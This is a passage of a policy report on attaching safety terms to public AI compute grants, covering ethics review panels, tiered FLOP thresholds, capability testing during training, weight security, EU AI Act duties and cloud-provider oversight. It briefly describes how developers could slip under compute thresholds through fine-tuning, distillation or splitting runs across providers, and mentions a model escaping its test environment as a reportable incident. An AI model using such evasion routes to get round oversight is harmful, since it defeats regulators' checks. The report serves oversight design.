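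This is probably the best evidence that the process can matter for a severe risk, because a short list of examples led the researchers to a danger they might otherwise have missed. It also shows that a review can identify a problem before anybody knows how to solve it. The grantor then has to decide whether to wait.

The letter includes no new survey results, no figures on how many of the 160 projects changed, and no information on whether the ESR has ever recommended against funding one. According to The Stanford Daily, researchers have also asked the ESR to look at projects outside the grant program that did not need its approval.

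The review may also have become part of the competition for grants. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* call lists the ESR's recommendations among its selection criteria, alongside the proposal's merit and its fit with HAI's priorities. In the first year, HAI chose the projects it wanted before the panel saw them. If the recommendations now help decide who wins, applicants have a stronger reason to write a good statement, but also a reason to hide risks the panel might not notice. An engineer interviewed in the first year feared the review would turn into a weighted score of scientific merit and social good.

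### Reviewing compute requests every month

A compute program would have to work much faster than Stanford's. Under the NAIRR call of May 2024, applicants who sent a request by the 15th of a month would get a decision by the end of that month. That leaves about two weeks for the whole review. At Stanford, the exchange between the panel and an applicant can take that long by itself, and it comes after the merit review has finished.

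The number of requests is an even bigger problem. The NAIRR Pilot's 900 or so teams and educators over two and a half years work out at about 30 a month. If two people read each successful request, as at Stanford, the program would need

30 × 2 × 12 = 720

readings a year. Stanford's first 41 proposals required about 82, shared among roughly 15 panellists, or five or six each. At the same workload NAIRR would need about 130 panellists. David Magnus, another of the ESR's chairs, calls scale its biggest challenge, because reviewing 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000.

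Most requests don't need a panel. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that having staff or junior researchers read proposals first could halve the number that professors have to review. NAIRR would still need about 65 panellists, but many of its requests come from educators, whose class projects are unlikely to be dangerous.

The European Union has used a similar filter on a large scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the procedure in the EU's main research program of 2014 to 2020. Every applicant filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and only those who declared one had to write more. At the European Research Council, which funds basic research, staff then checked whether proposals without obvious issues needed a full screening. Two or more outside experts did the screening, and the most serious or complex cases got a deeper assessment.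 The staff check matters because a checklist depends on applicants to recognise the risk. At Stanford, the panel found new issues in most of the proposals it read.

A monthly program could copy this by adding four or five questions to its request form. The questions could cover the risks that matter most for the machines on offer, such as whether the project will train a model to find security flaws or design biological molecules, and whether the team plans to publish the weights. Staff could clear most requests within the normal two weeks. A flagged request would wait for the next monthly decision, so only the few projects that need more thought would be delayed. Staff could also flag requests because of their size, but a small fine-tuning run can be more dangerous than a large climate simulation.

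Frequent decisions also make consistency harder. Stanford's panel discusses difficult cases together, which helps its members agree on what counts as a serious concern. If a different group of reviewers handled each month's requests, similar projects could get different answers. A small standing panel with a record of past decisions would reduce this risk. In its letter, Stanford HAI suggests a simpler option for NSF, adding one or two people with the right expertise to the existing merit review. It thinks this may take less time than setting up a separate process.

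In January 2023 the federal task force that designed NAIRR recommended that its operator work with an ethics advisory board. The board would help develop criteria for evaluating how proposed research might affect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and users would receive training on these subjects. None of the six criteria in the pilot's first call covered them. The proposed review was still narrower than Stanford's in one respect, because it might miss a system for designing poisons if the system violated nobody's privacy or civil rights until someone used it.

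Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act also gives NSF, which leads NAIRR, a broader instruction to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues in its merit review, according to *Contemporary Concerns* (2024), an article from UIDP, a network of universities and companies. In August 2024, NSF asked for advice on how to do this, and Stanford's letter was one of the replies. If NSF reviewed these risks when it awarded a research grant, NAIRR could accept that review for compute requests supporting the same project and concentrate on requests that no one had examined.

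Compute is easier to review than cash in one way, because a computing centre can release it in stages. The centre can give a flagged project a small allocation straight away, enough to prepare its code and data, and release the rest when the panel is satisfied. The team loses little time, and its early results may answer some of the panel's questions. If the project changes direction during its twelve months, the centre can ask for a new statement before releasing more hours.

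## Writing safety terms for large training runs

A checklist or an ethics panel would find little to object to in a university team's application to train a general-purpose model on thousands of accelerators. The team may intend nothing dangerous, and nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do until the team has trained it. The grantor therefore needs terms that apply after the award, during the run and until someone decides whether to publish the weights.

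### Proposals to tie review to size

In 2022, Heim and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford advised the Future of Compute Review, the UK government's review of the country's computing needs. They recommended that any national compute fund use "tiered access", meaning that projects asking for more compute would face more review. They also wanted the fund to consider both scientific merit and how carefully researchers tried to foresee and prevent risks when deciding who would get any compute.

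One argument for basing safety terms on compute is that models trained with more of it generally perform better, and better performance lets them do more good and more harm. The size of an allocation therefore roughly predicts how much care a project needs. Performance also depends on the quality of the training data, but researchers have no agreed way to measure that, whereas a grantor knows how much compute it grants.

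The UK's Future of Compute Review recommended in 2023 that the country create an AI Research Resource. Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and co-authors including Avin, Heim and Anderljung welcomed the idea in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. But they called the report a missed opportunity because it gave the new risks of AI only one short paragraph and made no practical recommendations for addressing them. They repeated the proposal for tiers, under which recipients of larger allocations would have to demonstrate responsible use or let outsiders examine their systems. They answered the worry that this would slow British research by saying it would affect only a few projects.

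The UK's AI Research Resource has separate calls for small and large awards. But the published terms for Isambard-AI are general terms of access and do not set tiers of safety review. Any extra safety terms for large projects would presumably be in the individual award letters.

Davies and Vipra recommended in 2025 that governments explore conditions on access to public compute, and these could include safety testing. However, they list the recommendation among their measures against value capture, and a program needs different staff to test models than to stop companies from keeping all the profit.

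### A scheme with three tiers

Whittlestone and her colleagues left the design of the tiers to the government. The scheme below is one possible version, with boundaries taken from European law. The European Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25. By the earlier estimates, a grant of 32 accelerators for 30 days falls in the lowest tier, the largest UK awards in the middle one, and 5,000 accelerators for 90 days in the highest.

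| Tier | Trigger | Evidence before the run | Checks during the run | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 10^23 FLOP and no warning sign | A short checklist | Usage records | None, if the project has not changed |
| Middle | 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, or a small project with a warning sign | Main risks, closest public model, test plan, a named person responsible | One test midway, incident reports | The team runs agreed tests and an outside reviewer checks them |
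| Large | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a middle project with a warning sign | Forecast from smaller models, security plan, contract with outside evaluators | Tests at each doubling of compute, incident reports, power to stop the job | Outside evaluators test the final model and a panel decides |

Warning signs would include a project aiming to make a model better at attacking computers or designing biological agents, starting from a model that belongs in a higher tier, or getting a worrying test result during the run.

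Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by writing a working exploit for an unfixed security flaw. The grant agreement should name the tests and the scores that trigger a response before training starts, because a team with a finished model has a strong incentive to argue that the scores were set too low. If the team plans to release the weights, the evaluators should also test a version of the model after removing its refusals.

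Each doubling of training compute reduces a model's error by about the same proportion, so testing after an eighth, a quarter and half of the compute makes more sense than testing every month. This schedule leaves a long gap after the halfway test, and Whittlestone and colleagues warn that the most advanced systems tend to develop abilities that are hard to predict. A cautious grantor could therefore add a test at three quarters.

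**Security of the weights.** If a thief copies the weights before the panel meets, the panel's decision about release no longer matters. The agreement could limit access to a few named people, require encryption and hardware keys, and have the centre block large outgoing transfers. Blocking transfers is awkward on an academic supercomputer, where many users need to move data in and out, so the centre may have to set aside part of the machine. If the team intends to publish the model, the strict measures can end once the panel clears it, whereas a company that wants to keep its weights secret has to guard them for years.

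The agreement should define which incidents a team must report, such as suspected theft of the weights, a model reaching systems outside its test environment, or a score above an agreed limit. It could require a brief notice within 24 hours and a full account within two weeks. A team should not lose its compute merely for reporting an incident promptly, or teams will have the same reason to keep quiet that they had after Naver Cloud's elimination in South Korea.

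**Power to stop a job.** A computing centre can already end any job on its machine, so the clause mainly needs to set out who may order that and on what grounds. One named official could pause a run immediately if the weights may have leaked or a confirmed score is over the limit, but only the panel could end it for good. If the software saves a copy of the model before pausing, the team loses little work. The panel needs a deadline for its decision, because 5,000 idle accelerators cost $240,000 a day at $2 an hour each. The clause also depends on the security terms to keep the model on the centre's machine, since the centre cannot stop a copy that the team has moved elsewhere.

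### Who judges the evidence, and what it costs

The team should run the first tests because it knows its model best, but somebody else should decide whether the model has passed. Program staff can make that decision for the small tier, and a panel shared by several programs could make it for the middle tier. The large tier needs specialist evaluators, and a government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is less likely than a company to have a commercial interest in the result.

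The grantor has a conflict of interest too. A ministry that has announced a national model will want it released on time. The ministry could reduce the conflict by giving the panel the final say, or by promising to publish the panel's advice even if it rejects that advice.

The table shows the estimated cost of the full review for a grant of 5,000 accelerators for 90 days, worth $21.6 million at the assumed price. The staffing figures are also assumptions.

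| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for testing | 2% of 10.8 million accelerator-hours | $432,000 |
| Outside evaluators | Five people for four months at $20,000 a month | $400,000 |
| Security engineers | Two people for six months at $15,000 a month | $180,000 |
| Panel | Five members for eight days at $1,000 a day | $40,000 |
| Total | | $1,052,000 |

The total is about 5% of the grant's value. The same review would cost nearly 23 times the value of a grant of 32 accelerators for 30 days, which is the practical reason for having tiers. Delay can cost more than the review, since leaving the whole machine idle for a week while the panel deliberated would waste $1.68 million of compute. Reviewers should therefore work while the job is running whenever that is safe.

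The grantor should probably pay for the evaluators, engineers and panel members. Many compute grants include no money for staff, and a university that has to find the $620,000 itself may give up on the project or look for the cheapest evaluator.

### Why compute is an imperfect trigger

Fine-tuning a powerful open model is the easiest way for a risky project to stay under a compute threshold. Under European guidelines for deciding whether a modified model counts as a new one, regulators generally presume a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, although they judge each case individually (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Upstage's Solar Open2 took roughly 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Modifying it with a grant of 32 accelerators for 30 days would use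 about 3% of that, which is far below a third but more than enough to remove its refusals or specialise it in cyberattacks.

Distillation causes a similar problem, because a small model that imitates a large one picks up some of its abilities without a large training run of its own. A grantor that counts only the small model's compute will underestimate what that model can do. Applicants should state on the application form which models will write or grade the training data. A project that copies a model from a higher tier should start in that tier and stay there until tests show that it belongs in a lower one.

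Better algorithms weaken any fixed number over time. If a given level of ability takes C₀ FLOP today and researchers need g times less compute for it each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t.

If g is 3, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need only about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, so a developer could build it without reaching the highest tier. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more teams cross the 10^25 threshold with models that are no longer considered advanced. Grok 4's training run already used about 50 times the threshold amount of compute.

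A team can also split its training between providers. If it uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP at a public centre and the same amount at a cloud company, each provider sees a middle-tier project, although the model belongs in the highest tier. Grant terms can address this by counting all the compute used to train the model, wherever and whenever the team used it. Applicants could declare the total and supply a cryptographic hash of their starting weights, so that a second grantor can check whether the first project produced them. A dishonest team could still hide a run, but it would then have to explain why its training record began with a model already halfway to its final performance.

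Compute remains useful because it is one of the few things a grantor can know before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of one of the AI Act's explanatory notes, points out that developers have to plan large runs and reserve the compute in advance, so they can tell beforehand whether they will cross the compute threshold.

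Capability-based triggers cover abilities gained through fine-tuning, distillation and better algorithms, because they apply however the model was made. But a team that wants to publish may not look hard for its model's most dangerous abilities, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Scores can also overstate a model's ability if the test answers were in its training data. A sensible scheme uses compute to decide which teams must prepare for testing, and test results to decide what they may do next.

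### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act combines the two kinds of trigger. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the provider, usually the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the market, can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also classify a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or hardware, but the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in July 2026.

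A provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks. Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice or demonstrating another adequate method.

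Providers of models below the threshold have lighter duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* page says every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers who release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

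The Commission and the member states divide enforcement of the Act between them, in what Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The Commission supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

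The European Commission can act without first imposing a fine. According to its *Article 93* page, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making such a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem during these talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

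### What a grant adds where the law applies

A condition that only requires recipients to obey the AI Act adds little, since they must obey it anyway. At most, it lets the grantor treat a violation as a breach of contract and cut off the compute without waiting for a regulator. A more specific condition can require things that the law does not.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A university could argue that a model it never releases is outside the rules, even if the model is dangerous and someone could steal it. A grant agreement can cover this period by applying its security and incident terms from the first day of training, so nobody has to work out when a model stops being research and goes on the market.

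A grantor can also require a panel to approve a model's release, and the panel can block an unsafe model before anyone downloads the weights. The Commission can ask a provider to recall a model, but that is a weak remedy once people have the weights. Grant terms therefore matter most for the open models that public programs tend to fund.

The law also requires more secrecy than a public program needs. Regulators must treat the information they obtain under Articles 53 and 55 as confidential. A grantor that has paid for the training run could require the recipient to publish its test results, except details that would help an attacker, so that other researchers could check whether the panel's decision was reasonable.

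The obvious drawback is duplicate paperwork. If a recipient has already prepared an evaluation for the AI Office, the grantor should accept it and ask only for what is missing. Outside the EU, grantors may have no such document to rely on, and the grant agreement could contain a project's only binding safety terms.

### The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026, the European Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which attaches both openness and safety duties to a very large award. According to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), one project can receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year. In return, the winner has to build a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters and make it widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses.

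Cineca, the Italian centre that hosts one of EuroHPC's supercomputers, summarises the rules in more detail in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). A company established and controlled in the EU must lead the project, and applicants need experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. The model must comply fully with the AI Act and with open science principles, "including open weights and architecture".

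The new competition's openness terms are much firmer than those of an earlier EU competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge. According to LUMI, the supercomputer in Finland that supplied part of the compute, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million GPU hours in the earlier competition. They could either release their models under an "open-source license for non-commercial use" or publish their findings, so a start-up could keep its weights by writing a paper instead. The new competition removes that option, although the phrase "open science principles" leaves it unclear whether the winner has to release its data and training code.

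The safety terms are more limited. Cineca's summary and the Commission's announcement mention no capability tests, checks during training or power to stop the run. The competition's guide for applicants may include some of these. If it doesn't, the safety condition only requires compliance with the AI Act, and the effect of that depends on a number the competition does not set.

The competition measures models in parameters, while the Act measures training in FLOP. The two can diverge widely because the competition favours "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, a model trained on 13 trillion tokens crosses 10^25 FLOP only if it uses more than

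10^25 ÷ (6 × 13 × 10^12) ≈ 128 billion

parameters for each token. A model with 500 billion parameters that used all of them would take 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and easily exceed the threshold. If it used 6% of them, the same share as Solar Open2, it would take only 2.3 × 10^24 and fall well below. The law would then not presume systemic risk, and the open-source exemption would remove the documentation duties. Unless the Commission classified the model on other grounds, its provider would mainly owe a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The winner could meet the competition's size requirement and comply fully with the Act without testing for any dangerous capability.

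These figures are close to the real project. On 19 June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news article, reports that the model will have about 500 billion parameters and come out in 2027. In October Domyn released a much smaller model, Domyn Edge, which it had trained on 13 trillion tokens. A larger model may well need more data, and with 30 trillion tokens it would cross the threshold at about 56 billion active parameters.

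The award might not supply 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that in a year takes about 800 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation. EuroHPC's whole network would need the equivalent of about 32,000 such chips for 2.5% of its capacity to be enough. That is plausible, since the network includes two exascale systems (EuroHPC JU, 2026), but the award is for "up to" 2.5% and could be smaller.

Domyn has promised more openness than Cineca's summary requires. Marchandon reports in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that the company's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told Reuters the model would be fully open-source and reproducible. To reproduce it, outsiders would need the training data as well as the weights. But Domyn plans to collect some data from governments and other institutions, which may not agree to publish it. If EuroHPC wants to hold Domyn to its promise, the grant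 agreement should specify which data the company may keep private.

The Commission also has two conflicting roles. It picked EUROPA to demonstrate European technology, and its AI Office will supervise the finished model. The scientific panel could provide some independence, since it can alert the Commission to a risky model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. EuroHPC could do more by making the later months of compute conditional on outside tests, because a project with a year-long award still needs the machine long after the first results arrive.

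### A consortium asks for 5,000 accelerators

Suppose six European universities ask a public program for 5,000 accelerators for 90 days to train a language model and release its weights. The full allocation would provide about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP (1.2 to 1.9 × 10^25 at 30% to 50% utilisation). The universities plan to spend 10% of the time on small trial models, 2% on safety tests and 88% on the main run, which would use about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

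This puts the project in the highest tier. If releasing the weights counts as placing the model on the market, the law will also presume that the model poses systemic risk. At the planned speed, the main run would pass 10^25 FLOP on its 58th day. But the consortium can calculate this before the run starts, so it should notify the AI Office within two weeks of settling the plan.

If the consortium used more than about 36% of the allocation on trial models and other work that did not feed into the final model, the main run would stay below the legal threshold. The final model might still be nearly as capable, and better experiments could even improve it. The program therefore assigns tiers according to the whole allocation, so the team can divide it in whatever way is best for the research.

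**Before the run.** The consortium names one university as responsible for the model, lists any compute it will get elsewhere, and discloses that GLM-5.3 will write some of the training data. Because GLM-5.3 is unusually good at exploiting security flaws, the panel adds more cybersecurity tests and sets the limit at the highest exploit-writing score of any open-weight model. The program immediately releases the first 10% of the compute, 1.08 million accelerator-hours, which is more than LightOn used on Jean Zay in 2025. The team uses these nine days of compute to train small models and forecast what the large one will do, while the computing centre sets up restricted storage for the weights. The panel reads the forecast as soon as it is ready and approves the main run.

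During the run, evaluators test the model on about the 10th, 20th and 40th days. The first two results are unremarkable, but on the 40th day the exploit-writing score is slightly above the limit. Because the weights are secure and the result is unconfirmed, the official in charge lets the job continue and gives the evaluators five days to check the score. They find that the training data included some of the test problems and their solutions. When they retest the model with new problems, the score falls below the limit, so the run continues. If the score had stayed above the limit, the official would have paused the run and the panel would have decided whether the team could finish the model, perhaps with different data.

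Before release, the evaluators test the final model, then retrain a copy to be as harmful as they can make it. The copy is weaker than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits and no better than other public models at biology, so the panel clears the weights for release. This is the most likely outcome for a project of this size, which is well behind the frontier. If the final model had exceeded the limit, the panel would have used the program's exception for unsafe releases. The consortium would still have published its paper on time, but it would have hosted the model or shared it with vetted researchers instead of releasing the weights.

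Whether the review was worth about $1.05 million depends on how often such a model turns out to be dangerous. If p is the chance that the panel would restrict the release and H is the harm that the restriction would prevent, the review pays for itself when

p × H > $1.05 million.

If the chance is 2%, H would have to exceed about $53 million. A serious cyberattack can cost more than that, but the restriction doesn't prevent attacks that would have happened anyway with another model. For a consortium well behind the best open models, the panel could reasonably use fewer outside evaluators and keep the full review for projects whose early forecasts come close to the limit.

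The agreement also has to reconcile the review with the duty to publish. If the weights are due six months after the compute runs out and the panel takes four of those months, the team has only two months left to document the model. The program could instead count the six months from the panel's decision and set a deadline for that decision, so that a slow panel cannot keep the model closed.

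## Reaching developers who can buy their own compute

The consortium of universities has to accept tests during training because it cannot get 5,000 accelerators anywhere else. A frontier developer can refuse the grant and its terms, and probably would, because even the largest public awards are small compared with what it already spends on compute. To influence such a company, a government has to attach the terms to something the company cannot easily replace, impose duties on its suppliers, or hope that the company's staff adopt good practices they learned elsewhere.

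### How one grant can bind a whole institution

Biology has a long-standing rule that applies to more than the funded project. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of genetic material. The guidelines set levels of physical containment, which concerns the laboratory, and biological containment, which concerns the organisms, for each type of experiment. A national committee of scientists and lay people and a biosafety committee at each university oversaw the work.

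The NIH guidelines cover all recombinant DNA research at, or sponsored by, an organisation that receives any NIH support for such research (NIH 2002). A laboratory funded entirely by a private donation therefore has to follow them if anyone else at its university has an NIH grant in the field. The reasoning is that biosafety practices are of little use unless everyone at an institution follows them.

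UNC-Chapel Hill's *Biological Safety Manual* applies the guidelines to the whole campus for this reason and lists the penalties for breaking them. NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for a noncompliant project and for other recombinant DNA research at the institution. It can also require the institution to get approval before starting any recombinant DNA project.

These penalties give NIH leverage over privately funded projects, because a project's university may have a lot of NIH funding to lose. Suppose a project would save $300,000 by ignoring the guidelines, its university has $40 million of NIH funding for similar research, and there is a 5% chance that NIH notices a breach and acts on it. If NIH would withdraw all the funding, the university's expected loss is $2 million, which gives it good reason to police its own staff. If NIH would withdraw only a tenth, the expected loss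 is $200,000, less than the project would save.

The rule did not cover companies without NIH support, and early proposals in Congress to extend it to industry did not become law. Many companies still submitted their recombinant DNA work to NIH for approval. They probably wanted to reassure the public and head off stricter laws, since some states and towns had begun to regulate the research. These submissions are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because a company that ignored the guidelines had no reason to send NIH anything. The version of the guidelines in the Federal Register (1994) still had a separate section on voluntary compliance.

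Officials also considered offering companies faster patent processing in return for following the guidelines. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a US government document, acknowledges that no law allowed the government to impose the guidelines on a private laboratory that refused its funding. But the government could require a company to certify that it followed them, in whole or in part, as a condition of faster processing. The offer could have reached foreign firms too, since foreign inventors filed more than half of the high-technology applications at the US patent office.

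An AI version of the NIH rule might require any organisation that accepts public compute to apply the program's safety terms to every general-purpose model it trains. This would work well for universities, because a team could no longer avoid the terms by moving its riskiest training run to donated machines.

The rule would probably fail with frontier developers, because extending the terms to everything they train raises L without raising the value of the grant. If the terms added 1% to Anthropic's recent spending on computing, they would cost about $100 million a quarter, more than four times the value of the very large grant in the earlier example. A developer could avoid the rule by not applying for a grant, or by applying through a subsidiary if the rule defined "organisation" loosely.

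Biology was also easier to regulate in this way. NIH could say in advance how much containment an experiment needed, whereas nobody knows exactly what a large model can do until it is trained. Most of the research could be done under containment, while AI companies earn their money by letting millions of people use their models.

### Terms on data, laboratories and land

A frontier developer may have all the chips it needs and still want scientific data, help from a national laboratory, land for a data centre or a quick grid connection. A government can attach conditions to any of these, much as US officials proposed to do with faster patents.

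The Genesis Mission, a US program to speed up science with AI, is a current example. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order that created it, describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection and calls for training AI models on them. It directs the Secretary of Energy to write standard agreements for using data and sharing models, and to set policies on intellectual property and trade secrets. Outside collaborators must pass vetting and meet uniform cybersecurity standards. The Secretary must also structure the partnerships to protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit".

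The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) show what these instructions became in a competition for $293 million of research funding. The main terms are:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Who can take part | No foreign entities without a waiver, and no participants under the control of a "Foreign Country of Concern" |
| Place of work | The United States, without a waiver |
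| Security review | Continuing checks for foreign influence; the department can restrict data, increase monitoring or end the award, and recipients cannot appeal the review decision |
| Openness | Technical reports go online unless they contain patentable material or protected data |
| Payment | Under the milestone version, only after the department accepts each piece of work; a decision on whether to continue comes after six months |
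| Exit | Either side can leave with 30 days' notice, without giving a reason |

These terms are firm, but the security review covers who takes part and which governments might influence them, so a wholly American team with a dangerous model could pass it. The teams also negotiate separate agreements covering data and work with the national laboratories, and these could add further safety terms.

The department could add a safety condition without rewriting the standard text. It negotiates the milestones for each award, so it could make one an outside test for dangerous capabilities and withhold payment until the team completed it. Such a test would be especially relevant to Genesis because the sample agreement includes "self-improving AI models" among the things the partnership is meant to develop and deploy.

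Companies appear willing to accept detailed terms to take part. The competition drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), and by October 2026 the program had 297 projects across 369 institutions. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 team awards. But the evidence doesn't show that a frontier developer would accept a term that delayed its main product.

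The government's bargaining position is also weaker than it looks. Large teams had to include a private-sector partner to apply, so the department and the companies needed each other equally. Eleven companies also pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, about eight times the competition's funding. The pledges included $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The government may hesitate to impose terms these companies dislike if it relies on their gifts.

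The award agreement covers only the funded project, so a developer could contribute credits without joining a funded team, keep its frontier models out of the project, or leave after a month. A lease on federal land would be harder to abandon, because the company can't take a finished data centre with it. But the company could still train its riskiest model at another site unless the lease covered all its models. A term that broad might persuade it to build elsewhere.

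### Duties on cloud providers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so the government could also impose duties on the companies that supply it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers secure their customers' models, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

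A provider could do much of this with information it already collects for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could estimate how much compute a customer used and distinguish large-scale training from ordinary use of a finished model. But a provider would need to see private code and data to check which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Some chips have a protected area that might let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, although in 2024 nobody had fully validated the technique in commercial use. Until someone does, a provider can enforce a compute threshold much more easily than a requirement to test a model halfway through training.

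A developer might try to stay under a threshold by dividing a run among several providers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. About 32,000 H100 chips would take 90 days to reach it at 40% utilisation. If the developer moved its partly trained model to a new provider every 18 days, each of five providers would see only

32,000 × (18 × 86,400) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

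Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also measure how fast a customer is computing. All five providers would then see a customer running about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second, fast enough to cross the threshold in three months. The developer would stand out less with a tenth as many chips, but the run would take about two and a half years, and the model would probably be out of date by the end.

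Developers with their own data centres are harder to oversee. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover them too, so that a company can't avoid the duties by classing its training as internal use. But the company would be checking itself, so an outside inspector would have to do the job that an independent provider does for other customers. A developer could also move its training to a country with weaker rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential.

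Their argument is mainly about technical feasibility, and US rules since then have concentrated on foreign customers. The 2023 order required providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a related proposal to require US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect information about their customers' identities.

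Export controls have since imposed firmer duties. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for licences to export certain advanced chips to China, including that the buyer screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a broader rule in November, meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by using data centres in third countries.

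According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

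The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would supply about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, around 0.5% of the estimate for Grok 4. The rule therefore covers customers from the listed countries even if they have far less compute than frontier developers.

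It adds no safety duties for an American developer training in the United States, however large the model. It also removed most of a January 2025 rule, including a control on exporting certain model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce.

Two bills in Congress also focus on foreign access. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article from a company in the data-centre business, reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22. The Cloud Security Act, which two members introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse of their services, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting might catch an unfamiliar customer who seems suspicious, but a cloud company has little reason to report a customer that spends billions of dollars with it.

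The EU's AI Act puts safety duties directly on the developer, whoever owns the chips. Cloud records could help regulators check whether a developer has declared its training compute honestly.

### Practices that spread without a contract

A frontier developer may also adopt a practice that began as a grant condition. It might hire researchers who learned the practice on a funded project, use a testing tool they wrote, or copy a method from their paper. The condition binds only grant recipients, so the practice has to be useful or respected enough for other developers to adopt it voluntarily.

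The history of the NIH guidelines suggests that grant conditions can influence organizations they do not bind. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, and many companies followed them though they had no duty to. But the companies also faced the possibility of new laws, so habit and professional respect were not the only influences. Good examples do not always spread, either. Connor Leahy's decision to withhold his copy of GPT-2 had no visible effect on the Brown students.

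A grantor is more likely to reach these developers if it funds methods that cost little to copy. Filtering hazardous material out of training data, for example, can add less than 1% to training compute. For a run the size of Grok 4's, 1% would be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.5 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $7 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. A public grant could pay for the slower work of finding out whether filtering damages useful abilities and how easily someone can undo it.

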